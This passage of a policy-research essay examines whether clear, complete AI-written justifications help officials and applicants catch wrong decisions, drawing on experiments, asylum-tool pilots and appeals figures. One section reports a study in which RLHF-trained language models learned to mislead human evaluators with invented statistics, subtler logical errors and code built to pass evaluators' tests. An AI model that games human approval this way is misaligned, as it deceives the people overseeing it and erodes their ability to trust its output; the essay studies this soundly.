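|---|---|---|
| Prediction task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Prediction task: trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Decisions: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decisions: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Decisions: trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

Performance on the prediction task gave no reason to prefer either explanation. In the decision task, people caught the AI's mistakes considerably more often when they saw similar meals. They accepted 78% of the right recommendations and 37% of the wrong ones, a gap of 41 points. With the list of ingredients, the gap was 29 points, which means they were worse at distinguishing right recommendations from wrong ones.

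The ratings were misleading too. People in the prediction task trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals, while people making decisions trusted it more when it listed ingredients, even though they missed more errors with that version. Among people making decisions, ratings of how well they understood the recommendations did not differ significantly between the two explanations. An agency that relied on prediction scores or ratings of understanding would have seen no difference between the explanations, and an agency that relied on trust ratings from the decision task would have picked the one that was worse for catching errors.

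Buçinca and colleagues think that the tasks differ in how much attention they demand. Predicting an AI's decision from its explanation requires studying the explanation, but someone judging a meal can just glance at the recommendation. This is consistent with a further study in which eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud. Most of them preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction task had. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention.

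The comprehension tests described earlier also require attention. An applicant who expects questions about a letter will read it more carefully than one who simply opens it at home, and an official who expects questions will read more carefully than one with forty files to clear. A good test score shows what people can understand when they try, which may be more than they understand when making an actual decision.

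The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But each person saw only about three mistakes with each kind of explanation, and the experiments used images and short lists. The results show that the two kinds of test can disagree, but not how often they would disagree for written justifications.

### When understanding helps

Results were better in a task where people could check an argument against a text. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the US law school admission test. A language model had answered six of the ten correctly. One group saw only the model's answers. The other groups also saw an explanation by the model, an explanation by an expert, or the probability the model gave each option.

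In another experiment, 100 people solved visual puzzles by inferring a missing panel. The researchers again chose questions so that the AI was right 60% of the time. The table shows how often people followed the AI's right answers and how often they replaced its wrong answers with the correct one.

| Task and support | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
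|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | not reported |
| Logic: language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 4.40 |
| Logic: expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 3.85 |
| Logic: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 3.26 |
| Visual puzzles: language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 4.10 |
| Visual puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 4.21 |

For the logic questions, the language model's explanations helped people both when its answers were right and when they were wrong. People who saw the explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the answers and 60% for the model itself. Someone who thinks understanding a justification leads to appropriate reliance would predict this result, because a logic question contains all the premises, so a reader who follows the explanation can check each step against the question and see where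 it fails.

The explanations of the visual puzzles did not help in this way. People rated their understanding at 4.10, close to the 4.40 for the logic questions, but corrected only 16.2% of the wrong answers. The differences between kinds of support were not statistically significant for the puzzles, and the two experiments used different people and different language models. Still, similar ratings went with very different rates of correction, so a high rating is weak evidence that people will catch errors.

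The result for the logic questions is promising but needs repeating. Each group had 20 people, who together faced 80 wrong answers. The group that saw the model's explanations corrected 38 of them, and the group that didn't corrected 22. The paper reports the same test statistic, to two decimal places, for corrections and for overall accuracy, so one is probably a mistake. The advantage in accuracy is large either way, but the evidence that explanations helped people detect errors is less certain than the paper suggests.

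Readers can also notice errors visible in the justification itself. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. A reader has to understand both statements to see that they conflict, so comprehension probably helps here. An attentive applicant would have reason to question a letter that gives the limit as €28,000 in one paragraph and €38,000 in another.

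Domain knowledge should help people catch errors that are not visible, although none of these experiments compared experts with other people. An adviser who knows the grant regulation can understand the refusal and also see that it ignores Article 9. She catches the error mainly through her own knowledge, and the justification helps by showing her which rule the system applied. A message such as the one about the unusual apartment could partly make up for a lack of that knowledge. In a grants office, the equivalent would be a note beside the recommendation that the file mentions a serious illness, if the agency can detect such cases.

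More time is less clearly useful. Cheng and colleagues' interactive explanations raised quiz scores, but participants took five to seven minutes longer than the control group. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people took longer to decide when they saw persuasive explanations but were no more accurate on average. Extra time probably helps when people spend it comparing the justification with the file rather than reading a longer argument for the recommendation.

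### Acting on what one has noticed

The third premise is that people act on their judgement. In a small experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 27 people visual puzzles and had them answer three times, first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation. People who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to abandon it when the AI disagreed. Each extra point of confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was associated with about 42% lower odds of switching.

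People therefore seem to act on their own judgement when they feel sure of it. This supports the premise, but an explanation can make people more confident without making their answers more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Average confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, then rose from 3.61 to 3.81 with the explanation.

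What people report about a system also doesn't reliably predict what they do. In the first apartment experiment, people were more confident in the clear model with two features than in the black box with eight, but they did not follow it more closely. In the second experiment, the two groups did not differ significantly in their confidence or in how closely they followed the model.

Participants in these experiments could reject advice simply by choosing another answer. The experiments therefore cover the easiest version of the third premise, in which nothing deters people from acting on a doubt.

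### Comprehension and reliance in the same people

The best evidence for both premises would come from an experiment that gives readers written justifications, tests how well each reader understands them, and counts how often that reader accepts right and wrong recommendations. None of the experiments described here does all three.

| Experiment | Measure of comprehension | Right and wrong advice counted separately? |
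|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | quiz | no advice to follow |
| Draper | quiz | no advice to follow |
| Xuan and colleagues | true, false or cannot infer | no advice to follow |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | predicting the model | yes, through estimated prices |
| Buçinca and colleagues | predicting the AI, by other participants | yes |
| Cohen and colleagues | self-rating | yes |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues come closest to answering this question, because in their first two experiments the same people predicted the model's output and then had a chance to correct it. They report averages for each group, but the data could also show whether the better predictors within a group were better at catching mistakes, though that result would still be about equations. Cohen and colleagues used justifications written by language models, but they asked people how well they understood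 them instead of testing them.

An agency could fill part of this gap by testing its own officials. It would randomly assign them to one of two designs, have them decide test cases that include known errors, and then quiz them on the justifications. The officials should decide all their cases before they learn about the quiz, because it may make them read more carefully than they normally would, as Buçinca and colleagues' prediction task apparently did.

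The quiz should also include a question about what the justification leaves out. Xuan and colleagues found that people who understood an explanation's content were not clearly better at recognising its gaps. If the quiz covers only the content, officials could get full marks and still accept the wrongful refusal, which would wrongly suggest that comprehension in general is useless.

### Training a system to satisfy its readers

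When a developer uses readers' reactions to improve the system, the quality of the justification starts to depend on the test. Many language models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate the model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict their judgments, then adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher with the second. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, this process can reward the features that made those answers convincing.

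Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with ordinary training methods, when nobody intends the model to deceive. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

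For the questions about passages, the researchers trained one model on people's judgements of such arguments and another on general preferences between chatbots' answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because people who evaluate programs mostly write simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
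|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions: chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, although the outputs were barely more accurate. The last two columns cover only items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there does not come from a change in which items it got wrong. Evaluators did not become careless either. They used the full three minutes for the passages both times, and after the training they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests.

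Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end up defending the other, which evaluators noticed. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their logical errors were subtler. The models had invented evidence before training too, but now it was more convincing. In one example, the model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The wrong programs also became harder to read and better at passing the tests evaluators wrote.

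Training had therefore removed some of the visible errors that make comprehension useful. Because the new arguments contained fewer contradictions, an evaluator who understood every sentence was less likely to find one.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct output. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often than the models trained for approval. The problem seems to be the reward, since the same kind of training worked much better with a different one.

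The models were small and are now outdated. Evaluators had only three minutes to check an argument against a passage of several thousand words, and the researchers did not test evaluators with more or less skill. The size of the effect could be quite different for current systems, which are more often right but may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

A supplier does not need reinforcement learning to get a similar effect. Suppose it has a model write four versions of each justification and keeps the one that test readers rate as clearest. Where the refusal is correct, this does no harm and probably produces a better letter. In the home-adaptation case, three of the versions state the income and the limit. The fourth adds that the applicant might qualify under Article 9 and that the file does not contain enough information to decide. Readers will probably find this version less clear,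 so the supplier discards it. They might also do worse on a comprehension quiz about it, because it contains more to understand.

Such selection makes approval less informative. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, *r* the share of right ones that readers approve and *w* the share of wrong ones that they approve, then the chance that an approved recommendation is right is

p × r ÷ [p × r + (1 − p) × w]

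Suppose a system is right in 80% of cases and readers approve 80% of its right recommendations. If they also approve 41% of the wrong ones, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did in one task before training, an approved recommendation has an 89% chance of being right. If they approve 65% of the wrong ones, the figure after training, that chance falls to 83%, only slightly above the 80% the agency could assume without any review.

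Persuasive writing can have a similar effect without any special training. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people who saw only an AI's predictions relied on them more when they were accurate than when they were not. Adding explanations of varying persuasiveness increased reliance on inaccurate predictions at least as much as on accurate ones. This analysis was exploratory, so the finding needs confirming. The result is somewhat worse than in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where explanations led people to follow correct advice more often but had no measurable effect on how often they overrode wrong advice.

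Developers can still use readers' reactions to find words that people don't know or sentences they misread. The risk arises when developers aim for approval and nobody checks whether readers accept wrong recommendations. A supplier that revises its justifications for clarity should therefore test each revision on cases with known errors, and report how often readers accept the wrong recommendations before and after the change.

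## Evidence from officials and affected people

Most participants in the experiments on explanation and comprehension were members of the public, and a wrong answer had little consequence for them. Officials know the rules better, see many similar cases and have to answer for their decisions. They may catch more errors, or they may stop checking for them after a long run of correct recommendations. Affected people differ from both groups because the decision applies to them whether or not they accept the reasons for it.

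### Caseworkers with language models

In 2024 the Home Office, the UK department responsible for asylum, tried two AI tools on real cases. One summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other finds and summarises the department's policy notes on applicants' home countries. Both supply material for the reasons decision-makers give, but neither recommends an outcome.

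The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that decision-makers with the AI summaries spent 23 minutes less per case reviewing transcripts than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. Those with the search tool saved 37 minutes per case. For both tools, reviewers checked a sample of decisions and upheld a similar share in each group, so the evaluation concludes that the tools did not appear to affect quality.

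The pilot is weak evidence that officials avoid over-relying on the summaries. Technical specialists read every summary first and withdrew the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so decision-makers rarely saw a faulty one. The evaluators also held 11 interviews to look for over-reliance. No interviewee felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people can be influenced without noticing it.

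The comparison was also small. Decision-makers logged 334 cases with the summary tool and 95 without it, and the evaluation does not give the number of decisions reviewed. Even if reviewers had checked every case and upheld about 90% in both groups, the true rates could still differ by up to about seven percentage points in either direction. Decision-makers reported their own times, and the department chose the participating units because they were available.

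Users complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, and some saved little time as a result. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot simple. A page reference would let an official check a statement in seconds.

*Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to the US food-assistance programme SNAP, cites a randomised trial of chatbots for caseworkers as evidence that accurate chatbots can help them answer factual questions. To estimate the overall benefit, an agency would also need to know how often the chatbot is wrong and how much its errors worsen caseworkers' answers.

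Language models can have trouble finding relevant evidence. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested them on documents from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models could help trace themes through a case, but could not correctly identify which casenotes contained information about the goals set for a family, especially in complex cases. A justification based on the wrong casenotes would omit relevant evidence. The study did not test whether caseworkers relied on the models' output.

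### Police officers who already had a view

The best direct test of explanations on officials is a 2023 experiment by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, *‘Just like I thought’*. In it, 124 Dutch police officers read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose between two locations on a map to help seal off the area around the crime. A mock AI system recommended one of the locations.

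The researchers randomly varied whether the recommended location fitted or went against officers' professional judgement, as established in earlier interviews, and whether the recommendation came with a one-sentence explanation. For the cash-machine robbery, the location that fitted was near the motorway, because officers expect such robbers to escape in fast cars. One explanation was that robbery suspects often flee via the motorway.

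Officers rated how far they trusted each recommendation on a seven-point scale. The averages, over 294 completed scenarios, were:

| Recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Against professional judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers' trust was about 0.38 points higher when the recommendation matched their own judgement. Explanations raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.40. The researchers conclude that officers trust recommendations that confirm their own view, and that explaining a recommendation does little to change this.

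Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 27% higher odds of following it, though the true figure could be close to zero or as high as 62%. Selten and colleagues did not hypothesise about whether explanations make officers more likely to follow recommendations, but the published estimates give a rough idea of the effect's size. If officers follow 70% of unexplained recommendations, and explanations work only by raising trust, an explanation would raise the rate to 70.7%, or to about 74% with the most favourable values in both confidence intervals.

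The two kinds of recommendation differed less than their labels suggest. Officers also rated how well each recommendation matched their professional judgement, and the published figures imply that those designed to go against it scored about 4.2 out of 7, which is close to neutral. An explanation might have more or less effect on an officer who is sure the system is wrong. The groups also differed slightly in their general trust in technology, which could account for part of the difference between recommendations that matched officers' judgement and those that did not.

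Nobody knows which location would have caught the suspects, so the experiment cannot show whether following the system was appropriate. If officers accept only recommendations that match their beliefs, they will reject some wrong ones that a newcomer would accept, but they will also reject right ones that could have corrected them. When the officer and the system make the same mistake, it goes uncorrected. For example, an official who has never heard of the hardship exception in Article 9 would refuse the home-adaptation grant even without the system. If the system also recommends refusal, this confirms her view, and a clear justification gives her no reason to reconsider.

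### When other evidence contradicts the advice

Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine despite warning signs, is well documented in aviation and healthcare. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments that tested for it in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants.

Participants acted as members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Half were told that the scores came from an algorithm, and half that they came from human consultants. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe.

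| Participants | Followed the lowest score from an algorithm | Followed the lowest score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Citizens treated the algorithm and the consultants alike. Civil servants' odds of following the algorithm were about half their odds of following the consultants. In every group, most people dismissed the teacher whose written evaluation was worst.

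These figures do not show that officials are good at catching errors. The experiment had no correct choice of teacher, so an official who overrode the score could have been making a sensible correction or giving too little weight to a score that was supposedly 95% accurate. The scores also came without reasons, and the evaluation that contradicted them appeared in the same table, whereas nothing on the screen contradicts the refusal in the grant case. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how officials respond to a visible warning than of whether they would find the exception themselves. The civil servants came from ministries, municipalities, the police and other bodies, so hiring teachers was probably not part of most of their jobs.

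Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested whether people are more likely to follow advice that matches a stereotype. In the second and third experiments, they gave the teacher with the lowest score either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one. Citizens of Dutch descent followed the score 12.3% of the time when the teacher had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% of the time when the surname was Dutch. This difference is significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which the researchers had planned because they predicted the direction.

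The experiment offers little evidence that selective following is specific to the algorithm. The rate roughly doubled, from 6.2% to 12.9%, when the scores came from consultants, but rose only from 10.6% to 11.6% when they came from an algorithm. The experiment was too small to establish that the two sources differ in this respect.

Civil servants showed the opposite pattern, following the score less often for the Moroccan name (5.0% versus 8.3%). The likely reason is the childcare benefits scandal, which had brought down the Dutch government a few weeks earlier. The tax authority had flagged benefit claims for scrutiny using an algorithm that took nationality into account. Officials checked the flagged claims by hand, but the data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory. Some families had to repay tens of thousands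 of euros.

A third of the civil servants mentioned this case when asked for an example of algorithms in government. Those who had not known that public bodies use algorithms followed the algorithm and the consultants at similar rates (6.9% and 8.8%). This fits the explanation, though those who did know may have differed in other ways. A government-owned body ran the survey, so officials may also have given the answers they thought acceptable. In the scandal, officials reviewed the flagged claims but did not protect the families, which is a reason not to rely on human review.

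Court records provide evidence over a longer period. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, which made risk scores mandatory in pretrial release decisions in 2011. Judges released more defendants at first, but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years. How officials use a system in its first months may therefore be a poor guide to how they use it later. Judges were also more likely to override a low-risk score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white defendant.

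Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think deference could grow as officials gain experience with systems that work well. The Kentucky judges instead went back to their old habits. An agency cannot assume either outcome, so it should repeat its known-error test after officials have used the system for a year.

### Acceptance is a different outcome

Studies of citizens mostly measure whether they trust a decision or find it fair. An agency can be transparent by making an algorithm accessible for others to inspect or by explaining the decision. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) separated these two forms of transparency in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* and reports that transparency affects how trustworthy people find automated decisions. The study draws on procedural fairness theory, which holds that people judge authorities by how they decide as well as by the result. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust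 in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* describes two further experiments and reports that explanations increased citizens' trust in these systems.

Selten and colleagues found no clear effect of explanations on officers' trust. This is compatible with explanations raising trust among citizens, because an officer knows the work and can compare the recommendation with her own view, whereas a citizen may have little to go on except the explanation. But higher trust among citizens does not mean that they have become better at recognising wrong decisions.

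Selten and colleagues used Grimmelikhuijsen's scale for the perceived trustworthiness of AI systems. Respondents rate how far they trust that the system used the correct information, gave a correct recommendation, assessed their situation honestly and used all relevant information. The applicant who reads that her income is €3,000 above the limit could sincerely rate the system highly on all four. She would be wrong that the recommendation was correct and that the system used all relevant information, because it ignored her hardship.

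An official relies on a recommendation by adopting it, and can still stop a wrong one before it takes effect. The affected person usually becomes involved after the decision, and her attitude changes the result only if it leads her to object, apply again or seek help. An applicant who accepts a wrongful refusal of a grant, for example, loses the grant. If the refusal was correct and she privately disagrees but does nothing, the outcome is the same as if she had agreed.

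Acceptance also depends on what people stand to gain, so it does not measure whether a recommendation is accurate. Someone who receives a grant by mistake has little reason to question it, however poor the justification, while someone correctly refused one may understand the explanation fully and still think the rule unjust. A planning applicant may disagree with the outcome but accept that the council heard her and followed its own procedure.

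Acceptance still has value. If people who have been rightly refused understand why, they can avoid a hopeless appeal and plan for something else. Public bodies also depend on people complying with decisions they dislike. The aim is for people to accept correct refusals and contest wrong ones. Measuring this, as with officials, requires separate figures for correct and wrong decisions.

### Reasons as something people are owed

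A defender of completeness and comprehension scores can drop the claim about reliance and argue from a duty to give reasons. When a public body refuses someone a grant, it uses power over that person, and on this view it owes them reasons they can understand, whether or not those reasons improve anyone's judgement. A city that sent unexplained refusals would wrong its applicants even if every refusal were correct. Courts enforce duties to give reasons without first requiring an experiment on appropriate reliance.

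On this defence, completeness measures whether the agency has given people what it owes them, and comprehension whether it has done so in a form they can use. Low scores are a reason to change the letters even if officials already make excellent decisions. This is also why a faster or cheaper system that gives no reasons would be unacceptable in many areas of government.

Reasons also help people respond to a decision. Someone who knows which income figure the city used can show that it is out of date, or, knowing which rule was applied, can ask an adviser about exceptions. In the interviews for *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, SNAP applicants complained that caseworkers interpreted the same policy differently, so applicants could not predict how their circumstances would count. One participant hoped that a language model could help people "understand where the problem [was]"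 and then appeal or reapply.

This is the best argument for the scores, and it gives them considerable support, but it also changes what they should measure. A text written to help someone contest a refusal has to include the evidence used, the exceptions considered and where to send an objection. The grant letter would not meet these requirements. A matching comprehension test would ask people what they could dispute and what they would do next.

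The defence also makes a practical claim, that better scores lead to more wrong decisions being corrected. Unlike the moral claim, this one needs evidence of its own, because a clear letter may help people find a mistake or may convince them that there is none.

The defence also does not justify inferring trust from scores. If 95% of a city's letters give complete and intelligible reasons, the city can truthfully report that it meets its duty to give such reasons in 95% of cases, but it cannot conclude that applicants can trust 95% of the recommendations or that officials can safely accept them.

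### Information that people cannot act on

In 2025, Schmude and colleagues interviewed experts about the French fraud-detection algorithm. The experts sorted 40 cards with ways of explaining or contesting decisions, then considered the case from the perspectives of a beneficiary flagged for fraud and the agency. They thought explanation and contestation had to be linked for either to work, and that neither would be effective if the policy behind a system conflicts with the values of trustworthy AI. A beneficiary might understand exactly why the algorithm flagged her and still have no remedy if the rules allow the agency to treat the flag as sufficient.

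The interviews also show a difference between individual and collective contestation, which matters when a system repeats an error. If the system never retrieves Article 9, a successful appeal gets one applicant her grant, but the system still recommends refusing the next applicant. An advice organisation that sees twenty similar refusal letters can spot the pattern, which no single justification reveals however complete it is, and can challenge the system itself.

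Public registers of AI systems could help by showing which agencies use which systems. Canada published its first federal register in November 2025, with 409 entries from 42 departments and agencies. Entries include details such as a system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and capabilities. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all the entries and reports that agencies use 86% of the systems internally, to work more efficiently.

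They argue that the register offers "visibility without contestability". It describes what the tools can do, but obscures the discretion officials exercise, the training they need and how they handle uncertainty. Even if an agency filled in every field, an applicant might learn only that a department uses a system to sort files, and not whether it sorted hers, how much weight an official gave the result, or what she could do about it.

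Das and colleagues based their interpretation of what the register leaves out on its text. They did not observe officials or follow people who tried to object, so they cannot say how often the gaps stopped an objection. A register also has a different purpose from a decision letter, and an organisation preparing a collective challenge may find a list of 409 systems very useful. Their argument is strongest against the idea that disclosure alone makes an agency accountable.

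"Internal" tools, such as those that summarise asylum interviews, may also shape decisions about individuals. According to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, the Home Office does not tell applicants when it uses these tools in their cases. If a summary leaves out part of an interview and the claim is refused, the applicant sees only that the refusal doesn't mention that part. She cannot tell whether the decision-maker considered and rejected it or never read it.

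EIN, an information service on UK immigration law, reports on a legal opinion about these tools. According to the opinion, both create new text for the decision-maker instead of just indexing the original documents. Open Rights Group, a campaigning organisation, believes this opens the way to legal challenges by applicants. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer in April to a parliamentary question about monitoring early use of the tools, states that decision-makers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim. That rules out automatic decisions, but a summary can still influence the person who decides.

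An applicant who wants to object therefore needs more than a complete justification. She has to know that a system played a part, get access to the material behind the justification, and reach someone with the authority and time to reconsider the decision. She may also need help. A completeness score could cover whether she was told about the system and perhaps whether she could get the material, but it cannot show whether anyone responds to her objection.

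### Appeals and corrected decisions

The number of appeals and the number of decisions an agency corrects can both mislead, although they have advantages over questionnaires. Appeals record what people do, and corrections come closer still to what matters. A hypothetical city that issues 1,000 grant refusals a year illustrates the problem.

Suppose 100 of the refusals are wrong. With the current letter, 10% of wrongly refused people appeal and 2% of rightly refused people do. The appeal body corrects 80% of the wrongful refusals it reviews and upholds all the others. The city then tries a letter that mentions exceptions and explains how to appeal, which raises the appeal rate to 40% among wrongly refused people and 5% among rightly refused people. A third letter is more persuasive but leaves out the exceptions, so only 5% of wrongly refused people appeal. In the last row, the city keeps its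 current letter but halves the number of wrongful refusals.

| | Wrongful refusals | Appeals | Decisions corrected | Appeals that succeed | Wrongful refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current letter | 100 | 28 | 8 | 29% | 92 |
| Letter with exceptions and appeal route | 100 | 85 | 32 | 38% | 68 |
| Persuasive letter without exceptions | 100 | 23 | 4 | 17% | 96 |
| Current letter, more accurate decisions | 50 | 24 | 4 | 17% | 46 |

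Sending the letter with exceptions and the appeal route corrects four times as many mistakes as sending the current one, but it also triples the number of appeals and raises their success rate. A manager who treats appeals as a sign of bad decisions would withdraw it. The last two rows have nearly identical appeal statistics, although 96 people remain wrongly refused in one and 46 in the other. The city therefore cannot tell from appeal figures alone whether its decisions have improved or applicants have given up on appealing.

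The people who appeal are not typical applicants either. They are more likely to have an adviser, a confident relative or enough energy to pursue the case. Many applicants for home adaptations are ill and may lack that energy. A letter that leads to more appeals may do so mainly among people who were already well placed to object, so the city should check who benefits.

A successful appeal also does not always mean that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available, because the applicant may have supplied a new medical report. Conversely, an appeal body that reads the original justification first may repeat a mistake in it. Appeal figures exclude people who apply again instead of appealing, even if they then get the grant. People who received a grant by mistake do not appeal, so the figures are almost no use for measuring wrongful approvals.

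A better outcome to measure is the share of all wrongful refusals that the city corrects, through an appeal or otherwise. In the example, this is 8% with the current letter and 32% with the letter that mentions exceptions. To calculate it, the city needs to know how many refusals were wrong, including those nobody contested. It can estimate this by having experienced officials decide a random sample of refused cases afresh, again without seeing the recommendation. If they found 20 wrongful refusals in a sample of 200, the true rate would probably be between about 6% and 15%.

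The city could randomly assign each applicant one of the two letters and compare how many wrongful refusals it corrects under each. This would directly test the practical defence of the scores, which is that a more complete and intelligible text helps the people who need it. The comparison would need many cases, since only a minority of refusals are wrong, and would take as long as the appeals do. The officials who review the sample would also find wrongful refusals of people who never appealed, and the city would have to correct those too.
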